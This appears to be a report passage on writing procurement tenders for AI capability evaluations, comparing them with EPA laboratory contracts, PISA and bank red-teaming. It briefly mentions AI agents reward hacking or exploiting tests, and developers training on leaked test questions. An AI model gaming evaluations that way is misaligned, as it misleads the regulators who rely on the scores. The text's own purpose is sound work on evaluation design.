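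The buyer must also decide how much the evaluation may change once it is under way. The *Magenta Book* notes that a change halfway through an experiment spoils the comparison between groups or between before and after. But new policies need flexibility, because officials adjust them and early findings raise new questions. The Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes the latest edition as a move from measuring what happened towards learning how to improve in real time. That suits an official trying to fix one programme, but a regulator that tracks AI models over several years should at least insist on the clear record of changes that the *Magenta Book* requires, and on a bridging test whenever the method changes.

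## Contracts that fix the method or require proof of equivalence

The school and college programmes set questions and left the methods to evaluators. Some other public buyers either prescribe the method or let contractors choose one if they prove that it gives equivalent results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried both approaches for chemical tests.

### A contract that prescribes the chemistry

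EPA's Superfund programme cleans up hazardous waste sites. Under its Contract Laboratory Program, commercial laboratories analyse soil and water from these sites, and EPA may use the results in court to make polluters pay. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Fraud Controls for EPA's Contract Laboratory Program Are Adequate* (2017) reports that 180 laboratories had performed over 3.7 million analyses since 1980, for about $431.5 million. If two laboratories measure different parts of one site, EPA has to know that a difference between their results comes from the soil.

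The programme uses a method-based specification. Its current statement of work (EPA, 2026) lists the chemicals to look for and the lowest concentration of each that a laboratory must be able to measure, and it sets out the procedures in great detail. For example, when a shipment arrives with a bottle for checking its temperature, the laboratory must leave an ordinary thermometer in the bottle for three to five minutes before reading it. The laboratory may not round any number until it reaches the final result, and it must round its detection limit up, so that 2.43 becomes 2.5. Such rules remove small differences like those that separated the institutes' first scores on GSM8K.

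Laboratories also have to run control samples alongside the real ones. A blank contains none of the chemical, so a positive reading reveals contamination. A duplicate shows how much the result changes when the laboratory repeats the analysis. For a spiked sample, the laboratory adds a known amount of the chemical and checks how much of it the method finds:

recovery = (reading with the addition − reading without it) / amount added

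If a water sample reads 20 micrograms per litre, and 65 after the laboratory adds 50, the recovery is 45/50, or 90 percent. Adding a known amount in this way, called spiking, is useful because it tests the method on the actual sample, where mud or other chemicals may interfere.

Laboratories must submit results to EPA in a fixed electronic format, and resubmit them at their own expense if they use another. They must also keep the raw instrument files for three years, complete enough for someone else to reconstruct the results. Few of the published AI results that Reuel and colleagues collected would meet this standard.

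The contract does let EPA request a modified analysis in writing, for example to add a chemical or lower a detection limit, but every other requirement stays in force. For tests that the programme doesn't offer, EPA can have a support contractor hire other laboratories. EPA's *Performance Work Statement for the Superfund Quality and Sample Support (QSS) Contract* (2021) gives tests for asbestos and PFAS (a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals) as examples. The support contractor, which also checks the laboratories' data, has a performance-based contract and can propose its own ways of working. EPA thus prescribes the method for the measurements it needs to compare, but not for the supporting services.

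### Checks and penalties

EPA's *Frequent Questions*, a page from about 2009, explains that laboratories had to analyse test samples correctly and pass an audit before they could win a contract. EPA then awarded fixed-price contracts to the lowest bidders. Choosing on price is less risky here than it would be for an open-ended AI evaluation, because every bidder offers the same procedure and has shown that it can carry it out.

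The checks continue after the award. EPA can include a proficiency test sample with every batch of up to 20 field samples. The laboratory can tell that it is a test but doesn't know which chemicals it contains or in what amounts. EPA also sends separate sets of test samples and scores the results. A score of 90 or more needs no response, and a score below 75 is a failure that the laboratory must explain and correct within 14 days. EPA can then schedule a remedial test and stop sending samples until the laboratory passes. It can also order a remedial test after a change of owner or the loss of many key staff, since good results depend on more than the written procedure.

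Bad results can cost the laboratory money, because EPA can pay less for them, reject the results for one chemical or a whole batch, or have the laboratory repeat the work for free. GAO's *Superfund* (1988), a report by Congress's audit office, found that EPA was already using compliance checks to decide what to pay and withholding samples from laboratories with unresolved problems.

Laboratories can still cheat by backdating tests, manipulating samples or skipping steps in the method. The EPA Office of Inspector General considered them a potentially high fraud risk because their profits depend on how many analyses they produce, the incentive problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The Office judged four of the programme's five types of control effective, but found that EPA had never formally documented its assessment of fraud risks. A laboratory that recognises a proficiency test sample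 can also give it extra care, so a good score may overstate the quality of its routine work.

### The case for letting laboratories choose

In 1997, EPA announced that it would move towards performance-based specifications in its rules for companies that must monitor their own pollution. Some of its programmes had required particular methods, and approval of an alternative often took several years. Under the plan in *Performance Based Measurement System* (1997), EPA would set numerical limits for qualities such as accuracy and precision. A company could then use any method that met them, if it documented the method's performance at the start and throughout its use. The existing methods would normally remain available.

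Crumbling and Lesnik (2001) argued against prescribed methods from inside the agency in *The Relationship Between SW-846, PBMS, and Innovative Analytical Technologies*. Waste samples vary so much that no single procedure suits them all. A laboratory may need to add a cleaning step or change how it extracts a chemical. If the contract forbids such changes, the laboratory can follow every instruction and still report a wrong number. They wrote that earlier Contract Laboratory Program contracts had this risk, although the programme had since become more flexible.

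They also argued that prescribing methods had weakened the profession. Laboratories had replaced experienced chemists with technicians who could run the equipment but not recognise a bad result, and instrument makers saw little point in developing tools that regulators might take years to accept. The evidence for this is mainly conversations with chemists, auditors and manufacturers, which is weaker than a comparison of results. AI evaluation has a similar risk, because a contractor paid to run a fixed harness has little need for staff who can tell why an agent failed.

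Crumbling and Lesnik add that the accuracy a buyer needs depends on how close the result is to the legal limit. If the limit is 50 and measurements have a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 10 is enough to conclude that the true value is below the limit, but with a reading of 48 it could be above. A cheap, rough method would be enough when the result is that far below the limit, and the money saved could pay for more samples. Similarly, a regulator needs a less precise test for a model that fails every step of an attack than for one near a risk threshold, provided the elicitation was good.

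Prescribing a test also shifts responsibility to whoever chose it. For example, one required test estimates whether waste in a landfill will leak poison into groundwater. If a company's waste passes and then leaks, Crumbling and Lesnik would blame the regulator that chose the test. An AI developer could make the same argument if its model passed a mandatory evaluation and later caused harm.

### Why the agency retreated

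Laboratories worried that nobody would accept their results from new methods. The Environmental Laboratory Advisory Board's *Recommendations for the Implementation of Performance-Based Measurement Systems (PBMS)* (1999) called for data from a new method to have the same legal standing as data from an official one. The board, which advised EPA, also warned that if every laboratory had to validate its method on every kind of sample, small laboratories could not afford to switch, and a policy meant to encourage innovation would discourage it. It suggested requiring less proof for a method that one laboratory would use on one kind of sample than for one intended for national use.

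State regulators had other objections. *Progress toward implementation* (2000), an article in the trade magazine *Environmental Protection*, reports that several states were unwilling to adopt the approach even if EPA fully implemented it. They expected compliance to be harder to monitor, since an inspector would have to judge whether the data were good enough instead of checking that the laboratory had followed the steps. They also feared that data from new methods could cast doubt on past decisions. EPA's own offices had produced implementation plans with little in common, so a laboratory might have to prove the same method in several ways.

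EPA later concluded that its "one size fits all" approach had not worked for programmes with such different needs and legal powers. It moved to a looser policy in 2008, according to its *Flexible Approaches to Environmental Measurement*. The conclusion was more about how the agency had introduced the idea than about the idea itself, which survives in some rules. A federal rule on fuel testing, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024), allows any procedure that meets set criteria. By contrast, the rule on PFAS in drinking water in J. J. Keller's *Analytical requirements* names the permitted methods and also requires laboratories to analyse a test sample every year and get a result within set limits.

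The Contract Laboratory Program kept its prescribed methods throughout. The 1997 notice had said that the new policy might not apply to it.

### How laboratories show that their results agree

To show that a method is accurate, a laboratory compares its results with a known value. To show that results are comparable, several laboratories measure the same material. The measurement standard ISO 5725 splits the variance of their results into two parts:

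reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + within-laboratory variance

The within-laboratory part is how much results vary when one laboratory repeats a measurement. The between-laboratory part comes from lasting differences, such as a badly calibrated instrument, that repeating the measurement doesn't remove.

In an invented example, an organiser dissolves exactly 50 micrograms of lead in each litre of water and sends samples to five laboratories, each of which measures the lead twice.

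| Laboratory | Readings | Average | z from the known value | z from the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49, 51 | 50 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 52, 54 | 53 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 47, 49 | 48 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| D | 50, 52 | 51 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| E | 57, 59 | 58 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Each pair of readings differs by 2, which gives a within-laboratory variance of 2²/2 = 2. The five averages have a variance of 14.5. Within-laboratory noise contributes 2/2 = 1 of that, because each average uses only two readings, so the between-laboratory variance is 14.5 − 1 = 13.5. The reproducibility variance is 13.5 + 2 = 15.5, and 87 percent of it comes from differences between laboratories.

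Two readings can be expected to differ by at most about 4 micrograms if they come from the same laboratory and about 11 if they come from different ones (2.8 standard deviations, as for the GSM8K scores). A buyer that only asked each laboratory to show that it could repeat its own result would have thought the measurements almost three times as consistent as they were.

Organisers of laboratory comparisons try to ensure that laboratories actually repeat their measurements. Eurofins (2022), a testing company, used a "split-level" design when it applied ISO 5725 to a comparison of wastewater laboratories. The two samples in each pair differ slightly, so a laboratory can't simply make its second result match its first. AI evaluators need a similar safeguard against stored answers, such as those Anand got from repeated requests.

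A proficiency test turns each laboratory's result into a score:

z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation

The assigned value is the best available estimate of the right answer. The organiser usually sets the standard deviation at a level it considers acceptable for the purpose, here 3 micrograms. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 requires action. If the errors follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation, a sound laboratory will get a warning about once in 20 tests and have to take action about 3 times in 1,000. Laboratory E's score is (58 − 50)/3 = 2.7, so it gets a warning.

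The last column of the table shows the scores if nobody knows the true value. The organiser then has to use the group's average, 52, and perhaps the spread of its results, 3.8. Laboratory E's score falls to 1.6, which is satisfactory, partly because its own error has raised the average and widened the spread. If all five laboratories had been wrong in the same direction, none of the scores would have shown it.

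### Seven laboratories and two definitions of "equivalent"

Diamond, Eaton and colleagues tested how a performance-based system would work in practice. Seven laboratories measured chemical oxygen demand, an indicator of organic pollution in water, with both an approved method and a new one that avoided hazardous chemicals. Most laboratories did well on purified water with a known amount of a standard chemical added. Both methods did worse on 12 samples of the kind the laboratories normally handled.

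The researchers applied two definitions of equivalence to the new method. One compared its results with those of the approved method, which they treated as correct. The other set targets without reference to the approved method, such as recovering between 90 and 110 percent of a known added amount. In the study's summary table, only laboratory 7 passed the comparison and none met the targets, although according to the abstract one laboratory did meet them. Three laboratories would have passed with looser but common targets of 80 to 120 percent for recovery and 20 percent for precision, so the number of qualified contractors depended on how the buyer wrote the criteria.

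Most laboratories using the approved method also missed the stricter targets. Only one laboratory's results were reliably within 90 to 110 percent. A tender that demanded this accuracy might have excluded nearly every laboratory, including those using the approved method, so a buyer should check its accuracy limits against what laboratories currently achieve before putting them in a contract.

Comparing a new method with an approved one can also reward noisy work. In laboratory 1, the two methods differed by about 150 milligrams per litre on average, but the differences went in both directions and the bias was not statistically significant. In laboratory 3, which was far more precise with the approved method, a gap of 40 milligrams was highly significant. An AI contractor could similarly claim that its harness matched a reference harness after making so few runs that no difference could be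 significant. The buyer should require evidence that the difference is smaller than a stated limit, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equivalent.

Other rules define equivalence according to the buyer's decision. For PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, J. J. Keller's *Conducting the comparison study* (2024) reprints a US rule that allows no false negatives. If the required method measures a sample at or above the level of concern, the alternative method must do so too. This suits a buyer with a risk threshold, because missing a dangerous sample is worse than a false alarm. A regulator could similarly require a new AI test to flag every model that the old test flagged, even if the two tests gave different scores.

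A buyer may also be able to correct the results of a method that is consistently wrong. Method 301, EPA's procedure for validating alternative tests of air pollutants, measures bias against a reference value and sometimes allows a correction factor, according to the online US federal regulations (eCFR). But the factor applies only to the source the company established it for, such as a particular factory. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be a correction that holds only for one contractor's harness on one kind of task.

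### One school test in many countries

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) applies a common method on a much larger scale. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has used it to test 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science since 2000, usually every three years. International contractors write the test and the scoring guides, and a national centre in each country runs the test. Countries can't substitute their own questions. Two translators normally translate the test independently, a third person reconciles their versions, and an international team checks the result.

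The technical standards also cover who takes the test. A country should exclude no more than 5 percent of its 15-year-olds, and at least 85 percent of the selected schools and 80 percent of the selected students should take part. The OECD can leave out a country that falls short, as it did with the United Kingdom in its main comparisons for 2003. A country can meet the standards and still produce doubtful data. In 2018, some Spanish students rushed through a set of simple reading questions and gave implausible answers, so the OECD withheld Spain's reading results from the December 2019 release and published them in July 2020. It found the problem by examining response patterns, which is similar to reading an AI agent's transcripts.

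PISA keeps some questions secret and reuses them so that results can be compared over time. These repeated questions serve as a bridging test within the main test. If students find the new questions harder than those in the last test but do as well as before on the repeated ones, the statistical model attributes the lower raw scores to harder questions rather than weaker students.

The link is never exact, because a different set of common questions would have given a slightly different answer. The OECD calls this uncertainty the link error. For reading between 2012 and 2015, it was about 5.3 points on a scale where most countries average between 400 and 550. If sampling students gives a country's average a standard error of 2.5 points in each year, the standard error of the change is

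√(2.5² + 2.5² + 5.3²) = 6.4 points

A change in the country's score would have to be about 12 or 13 points to be statistically significant, compared with 7 if the link were perfect. Testing more students wouldn't reduce the link error.

In 2015, most countries taking the OECD's PISA tests moved from paper to computers. The OECD had run a trial that randomly assigned students to one or the other, and it used the questions that were equally difficult in both forms to link the scales. John Jerrim and colleagues later analysed the trial data from Germany, Ireland and Sweden. They found that students did noticeably worse on computers, and that the OECD's adjustment removed most but not all of the gap. An adjustment based on many countries together can also be wrong for any one of them. A regulator that changes its evaluation harness faces the same difficulty, because the average effect on five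 old models may not be the effect on a new one.

The OECD changed its statistical model in the same year. It gave some questions more weight than others, let a question's difficulty differ between countries where the data supported this, and no longer counted unreached questions as wrong. Most trends barely changed, but a few changed a lot. Between 2012 and 2015, Vietnam's mathematics score fell by 17 points and Taiwan's by 18. Vietnam still took the test on paper, so a switch to computers couldn't explain its decline. When the OECD rescaled the 2012 data with the new model, most of both declines disappeared. It could do this only because it still had students' answers to individual questions.

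### Attacks on banks

TIBER-EU, a framework for testing the cyber defences of banks and other financial firms, fixes the process but not the method. The European Central Bank published it in 2018 and updated it in 2025 to fit the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires larger financial firms to undergo such tests at least every three years. Hired hackers, called a red team, attack the firm's live systems while most of its staff, including its defenders, don't know about the test.

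The framework sets out the stages, the people responsible for each and the reports they must write. One provider studies who might attack the firm and how. The red team turns these findings into attack scenarios, with targets such as gaining control of a payment system. Under the EU rules, outside testers need references from at least five earlier assignments and a leader with at least five years' experience. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm draws up a plan to fix the weaknesses.

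Within these limits, the red team can choose its attack and change it during the test. Prescribing the steps would make little sense, because real attackers don't follow a script and a bank that knew the script could prepare for it. If the team gets stuck, the few people at the bank who know about the test can help, for instance by giving it access to an internal computer so that it can also test the inner defences.

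After the test, the supervising authority issues an attestation that the firm carried it out according to the rules. Authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test, so an international bank doesn't need a separate one for each of them. They can rely on the test having covered important systems, used qualified testers and led to a plan for repairs.

The attestation doesn't grade a bank's defences, though, and recognising it doesn't make the findings comparable. One bank's red team might reach the payment system unaided in three weeks, while another's might take ten weeks and need help. The first bank may have weaker defences, or its red team may have been more skilled or had an easier scenario. Both banks would receive the same attestation. Regulators in different countries could use a similar arrangement to accept each other's red-teaming of an AI model, but not to decide which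 of two models is safer.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The laboratory programmes depend on materials with known contents, such as a litre of water in which the organiser has dissolved 50 micrograms of lead. Nobody can prepare an AI model with a known level of cyber capability in the same way. The 1997 EPA notice excluded measurements for which nobody can make a stable reference standard, and most AI evaluations would fall under that exclusion.

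It also excluded properties that the test itself defines. The result of the landfill test, unlike the amount of lead in water, depends on using the prescribed liquid for the prescribed time. A score on a benchmark with ten attempts and a 2.5 million token budget also depends on the prescribed procedure. Contractors can reproduce the score only by using the same procedure, and doing so doesn't show that it reflects real-world risk.

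A buyer could store the weights of an open model and send the same copy to every contractor. This would give them a stable item to test, but its assigned value would have to come from the contractors' own results, the same weakness that let laboratory E pass. Testing an old model may also fail to reveal differences between contractors that matter for a new one. Contractors with different token budgets would have agreed about Model E in the Network's hacking exercise, but they could disagree widely about a newer model. Diamond and colleagues found a similar problem in chemistry, where good results on purified water did not carry over to real samples.

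AI systems also change faster than these programmes were designed for. If a regulator took a year to validate a method, then at the pace AISI measured, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double more than twice in that time. A developer can update a hosted model between two contractors' tests, in which case the contractors are testing different versions of it.

AI tests become less useful once developers know the questions. A laboratory can measure lead repeatedly without changing how it behaves, and PISA can reuse a question because few students see it before the test. But when a contractor tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to record every question and could train its next model on them. TIBER-EU avoids this problem by designing a new attack for each bank, but that leaves no common tasks for comparing banks. An AI regulator that wants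 to compare models needs to keep some tasks the same, so it has to limit who sees them and replace them before they leak. The old and new tasks must overlap enough to link the results.

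## What the tender should fix and what it should leave open

A regulator writing a tender in late 2026 has more guidance than the European Commission had in 2025, but none of it covers everything a regulator buys. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a best-practice document for external evaluators. It covers automated evaluations that someone else has already built. It excludes agent tests, red-teaming and human uplift studies, and gives no advice on building new tests or interpreting results, all of which the Commission's tender covers. The Network says that many of the document's practices also suit agent tests, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announces further guidance with a particular focus on agents.

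The other main document is AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks that NIST released as a draft in January 2026. According to the draft, as reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), such benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable, and less well when tasks are subjective, keep changing or involve people. Testing whether a model helps a novice attack a network involves people, and the answer has already changed within months. A buyer can therefore take rules on scoring, logs and statistics from these documents, but must decide for itself what to require of attack scenarios and human participants.

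The table lists a suggested treatment of each item for a buyer that wants to compare results from several contractors. Contractors may exceed a minimum. "Free" means that the contractor chooses and discloses its choice.

| Item | Treatment | What the tender should say |
|---|---|---|
| Decision served | Fix | What the regulator may do with the result, and when |
| Claim | Fix | One statement that the results could contradict |
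| Construct | Fix | The attacker, the target, the kind of help and what the test leaves out |
| System version and safeguards | Fix | The exact version and host, and whether safeguards are on, off or both |
| Tasks | Fix a core, leave the rest free | A private common set that someone other than its author has checked |
| Harness | Fix a baseline, leave the rest free | One shared harness, plus the best one the contractor can build |
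| Elicitation effort | Minimum | Separate practice tasks and a rule for when to stop |
| Budget | Minimum, with fixed reporting points | A large token cap, with results at several smaller budgets |
| Number of runs | Minimum | Enough runs to support the claim |
| Scoring | Fix | One scorer, and one rule for counting attempts and exploits |
| Uncertainty | Minimum | An interval and a statement of what it covers |
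| Logs | Fix | Every attempt, in one file format |
| Reporting format | Fix a few fields, leave the rest free | The numbers another researcher would need |

### The question itself

The buyer has to write the first three items because only the buyer knows how it will use the results. France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to ask which results would change the next step. If a regulator would demand stronger safeguards at a success rate of 10 percent and take no further action at 40 percent, it doesn't need to pay for an evaluation precise enough to distinguish 40 percent from 50.

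OpenAI sorts claims into three kinds and matches a harness to each. An evaluator who claims that a model can do something should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build. An evaluator who claims that one model outperforms another should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with either a shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. An evaluator who claims that safeguards hold should first attack them with the best method within a realistic attacker's means.

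Contractors could reasonably answer the question "Does the model help a novice attack a network?" by testing the model's peak ability, its lead over last year's model or its refusals, and each test would need a different harness. A more useful starting point would be a claim that a contractor can show to be false, such as "A person with no security training can use this model, as the public gets it, to take over an undefended company network in at least one attempt in ten."

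OpenAI's advice on comparisons largely agrees with the Network's, but its example of a shared harness is its own product, Codex. Codex is open source, so rivals can inspect it, though it may still suit OpenAI's models best. A regulator could instead build its baseline on software that no developer of a tested model controls, such as AISI's open-source framework Inspect. OpenAI also leaves claims about misalignment for later work, so its scheme helps little with the Commission's loss-of-control lot.

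The buyer can specify the construct by describing a scenario. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for this, developed with 17 specialists from the US financial sector. A worksheet records the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures of success. The researchers used a language model to generate 107 scenarios from six use cases and checked the output by hand at every stage. That is about 18 scenarios per use case, which gives an idea of how many different tests could fit one short question in a tender.

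Their checklist for finished scenarios also covers assumptions about an attacker's ability, motives and constraints. In the network question, that would mean specifying whether the novice works alone, how long they have and whether anyone is watching the network. Choong and colleagues haven't yet formally tested the checklist with specialists, and they leave open how similar two scenarios must be before their results can be compared. Until someone works that out, the safest course is to give every contractor the same scenario.

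### The system under test

The tender should specify the model's version, host and settings as well as its name. The Network warns that different hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one compresses the weights or allows less text. For a hosted model, the regulator should also get the provider to keep that version unchanged until testing ends.

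Whether safeguards stay on during the test should depend on the claim the test is meant to support. Testing with safeguards on shows what a novice would get from the model today, while testing with them off shows what would become available if someone found a way around them and shared it. A regulator may need both results, but contractors should never average them. OpenAI wants reports to state how many attempts ended in refusals, because the score otherwise doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failed attack.

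The draft of AI 800-2 treats internet access as an especially important choice, because a model with access can look up the answers. But a real attacker would have internet access. The regulator could switch it off for the common tasks and let contractors allow it on other tasks, provided they check the transcripts for copied solutions.

### Tasks and harness

An error in the core tasks would affect every contractor. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Because its answer key contained errors, an agent that confidently solved a task could be marked down as overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved. Someone who didn't write the core tasks should therefore try to solve them before the contractors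 start.

Outside the core, contractors can choose their own tasks, but they should say how they determined the tasks' difficulty. This matters most for long tasks, where measuring human performance is expensive. METR has 31 tasks that it thinks would take a person eight hours or more, but it has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

The tender can require each contractor to run the core twice, once with a shared baseline harness and once with the best harness it can build for the model. If a model scores 30 percent with the first and 50 percent with the second, the regulator can use the 30 to compare models and the 50 to judge risk. The 20-point difference is what the contractor's work added. If a contractor's own harness never beats the baseline, either the models it tests don't benefit from tuning or the contractor is putting in too little effort.

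### Elicitation and budget

The tender can set a rule for when the contractor may stop trying to elicit a model's abilities, for example after three successive changes have failed to raise the score on practice tasks. Nobody can fix in advance how well a contractor will elicit those abilities, and counting staff days would reward slow work. The Network also wants evaluators to record each change they make, the reason for it and its effect.

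The Network suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators use 70 to 80 percent of a test's items for tuning and keep 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation, so that practice tasks stay separate from reported ones. For a set of 60 tasks, that would leave only 12 to 18 for the final evaluation, and the standard error of a success rate near 50 percent would be 12 to 14 percentage points. The Network acknowledges that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentage. METR does roughly the opposite, adjusting its set-up on a small group of tasks and then reporting results from a larger one. A tender should therefore require the separation but leave the proportions open. The buyer can enforce the separation most simply by withholding the final tasks until the contractor has declared its settings final.

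A token budget taken from general guidance may be far too small. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article on NIST's draft, gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example limit for an agent. No model that AISI tested could finish its 32-step network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. The units may differ, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The buyer should set a high cap and also specify smaller budgets, such as 10 and 30 million tokens, at which every contractor reports results. Contractors can take these results from the logs of their longest runs, as long as they all tell the model the same thing about its budget.

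OpenAI adds that if performance is still rising at the largest budget, the report should call the result a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. Many criminals could afford an attack that works in only 5 percent of attempts if each attempt costs $40, because a success would then cost $800 on average.

### How many runs, and what the margin means

The number of runs depends on what the buyer wants to learn. The Princeton researchers note that NIST's draft distinguishes two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's answers and the choice of test items. For *T* tasks with *n* runs each,

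variance of the average score = task variance/T + run variance/(T × n)

The task variance measures how much success rates differ between tasks, and the run variance measures how much outcomes differ between runs of the same task. Suppose a model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. METR describes roughly this pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The task variance is then 1/6 and the run variance is 1/12.

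If the buyer only wants to know how the model does on these exact tasks, the first term disappears.

| Design | Standard error for similar tasks | Standard error for these exact tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, 1 run each | 6.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 60 tasks, 5 runs each | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 120 tasks, 1 run each | 4.6 points | 2.6 points |

A buyer that wants to measure hacking ability in general should therefore pay for more tasks before paying for more runs of each task. But if it wants to know whether two contractors get the same result from the same tasks, it should pay for repeated runs first.

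The Princeton researchers used five runs per task and asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because two models can have the same average even if one always fails the same tasks and the other fails at random. The researchers had in mind companies deploying AI, for whom random failures are worse. They are also worse for a regulator worried about misuse, since an attacker can try again.

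Measuring rare successes takes even more runs. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that a success rate is below 10 percent, an evaluator needs 29 attempts without a single success, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is just under 0.05. Ten failures in a row would be compatible with a rate as high as 26 percent. If a tender pays for only ten attempts, the results can't show with that confidence that the model succeeds less than one time in ten, even if it fails every attempt.

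ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent, so a rival's score of 87 percent may not show that it is better. This interval doesn't cover how much the score would change with a different evaluator, and neither do the margins in the three institutes' tests of Llama. The tender should therefore require contractors to state what their margins include.

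The tender can leave the choice of statistical method to the contractor if the buyer receives the result of every run. NIST has also published AI 800-3, a report on a family of statistical models that separate such sources of variation. NIST applied them to data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that they often quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A buyer with the individual results can fit such a model later, whatever method the contractor used.

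### Scoring and logs

The Network wants scoring to be comparable even where the aim allows prompts and settings to differ. The easiest way to do this is to have one party score everything. Contractors could build whatever harness they liked for the common tasks and send in the logs, and the regulator would run the same scoring software on all of them. If a language model does the scoring, its version and instructions also need to stay the same, and people should check a sample of its scores in each language and type of task.

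The scoring rules should also specify how to combine several attempts at a task and how to treat exploits. A regulator could count exploits as failures in the main score and list them separately.

The tender should specify which logs contractors must keep, because a buyer can't recover records that the contractor didn't save. The Network recommends keeping the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test environment and the records of any automated judge. Evaluators should also save the version of the code and label each run as debugging or final. CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote AI 800-2, advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating.

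Such records can also be useful to other people, as METR's published data show. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalysed more than 65,000 of METR's runs to study how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, which the usual curve of success against task length can't show. The analysis needed at least two runs per task, so it would have been impossible if the contractor had kept only averages or run each task once. Stored results also make mistakes easier to fix. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in the statistics behind its estimates, which takes a new calculation but no new testing.

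### The dispute over report templates

Members of the Network agreed in February 2026 that report templates help others repeat an evaluation. They could not agree on how flexible templates should be, because evaluations vary so much. ISED later argued that templates must remain flexible and that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also aims to make evaluations comparable without rigid formats, by describing their parts in common terms.

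The case for a stricter template comes mainly from other fields, such as the American college grants, where reviewers could not use nearly half of the better evaluations because their statistics were unclear or incomplete. ISED itself proposes that every report cover at least the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. So the disagreement is mostly about how detailed the requirements should be.

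Contractors can game some kinds of field. For example, a contractor can tick a box marked "checked for reward hacking" after glancing at two transcripts. It's harder to fake the number of transcripts read, the number of exploits found, and the runs in which they occurred. A tender could fix perhaps 20 fields like these, with units, and leave the rest of the report to the contractor. Uplift studies would need their own fields, such as the number of participants who dropped out, which has no equivalent in a benchmark. The figure of 20 is a guess, which the buyer can check by having every contractor complete the template for a small trial run and comparing how they understood it.

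Different readers should get different versions of the report. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need details of a weakness to fix it. The buyer should receive the full report and decide with the contractor what to leave out of the other versions.

### Changing the test during the contract

Any contract that lasts several years will probably need a new test before it ends. In January 2026, METR moved from the first version of its time-horizon test to Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and changed 53 others. It also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect. As a bridging test, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured.

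The new test changed models' scores by different proportions. Among the seven models for which METR lists old and new estimates, those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. The geometric average of the seven changes is about −4 percent, so a regulator that converted old scores with a single average factor would have barely changed GPT-5's score. GPT-5 would have been under a three-hour threshold on the old test and over it on the new one.

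Since METR had changed both the tasks and the software, it also tried to separate their effects. For three models, it published estimates for all four combinations, here in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

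On the old tasks, o3's estimate was lower with the new software, but on the new tasks the software made almost no difference. The margins of error are wide (o3's first estimate could be anywhere from 49 to 171 minutes), so part of this is noise. Still, when METR compared results task by task on the old set, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, the old software. METR concluded that most of the overall change came from the tasks and random variation. It couldn't have known this if it had only compared the old tasks and software with the new tasks and software.

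The new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and it accepted a small change in the quantity it estimates in return for a better test. A research group can make that choice, but a regulator that has promised providers a stable standard would have to explain it to them.

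Some older models were no longer available for re-testing, though METR had run two of them on the new tasks with the old software before their developers withdrew them. A tender should therefore require the bridging test while the old method and models are still available. The bridging test should include weak models as well as strong ones, since their scores may move in opposite directions. The tender should also require the contractor to number each version of the evaluation, change tasks and software separately on at least a few models, and report results from both the old and new versions for a time.

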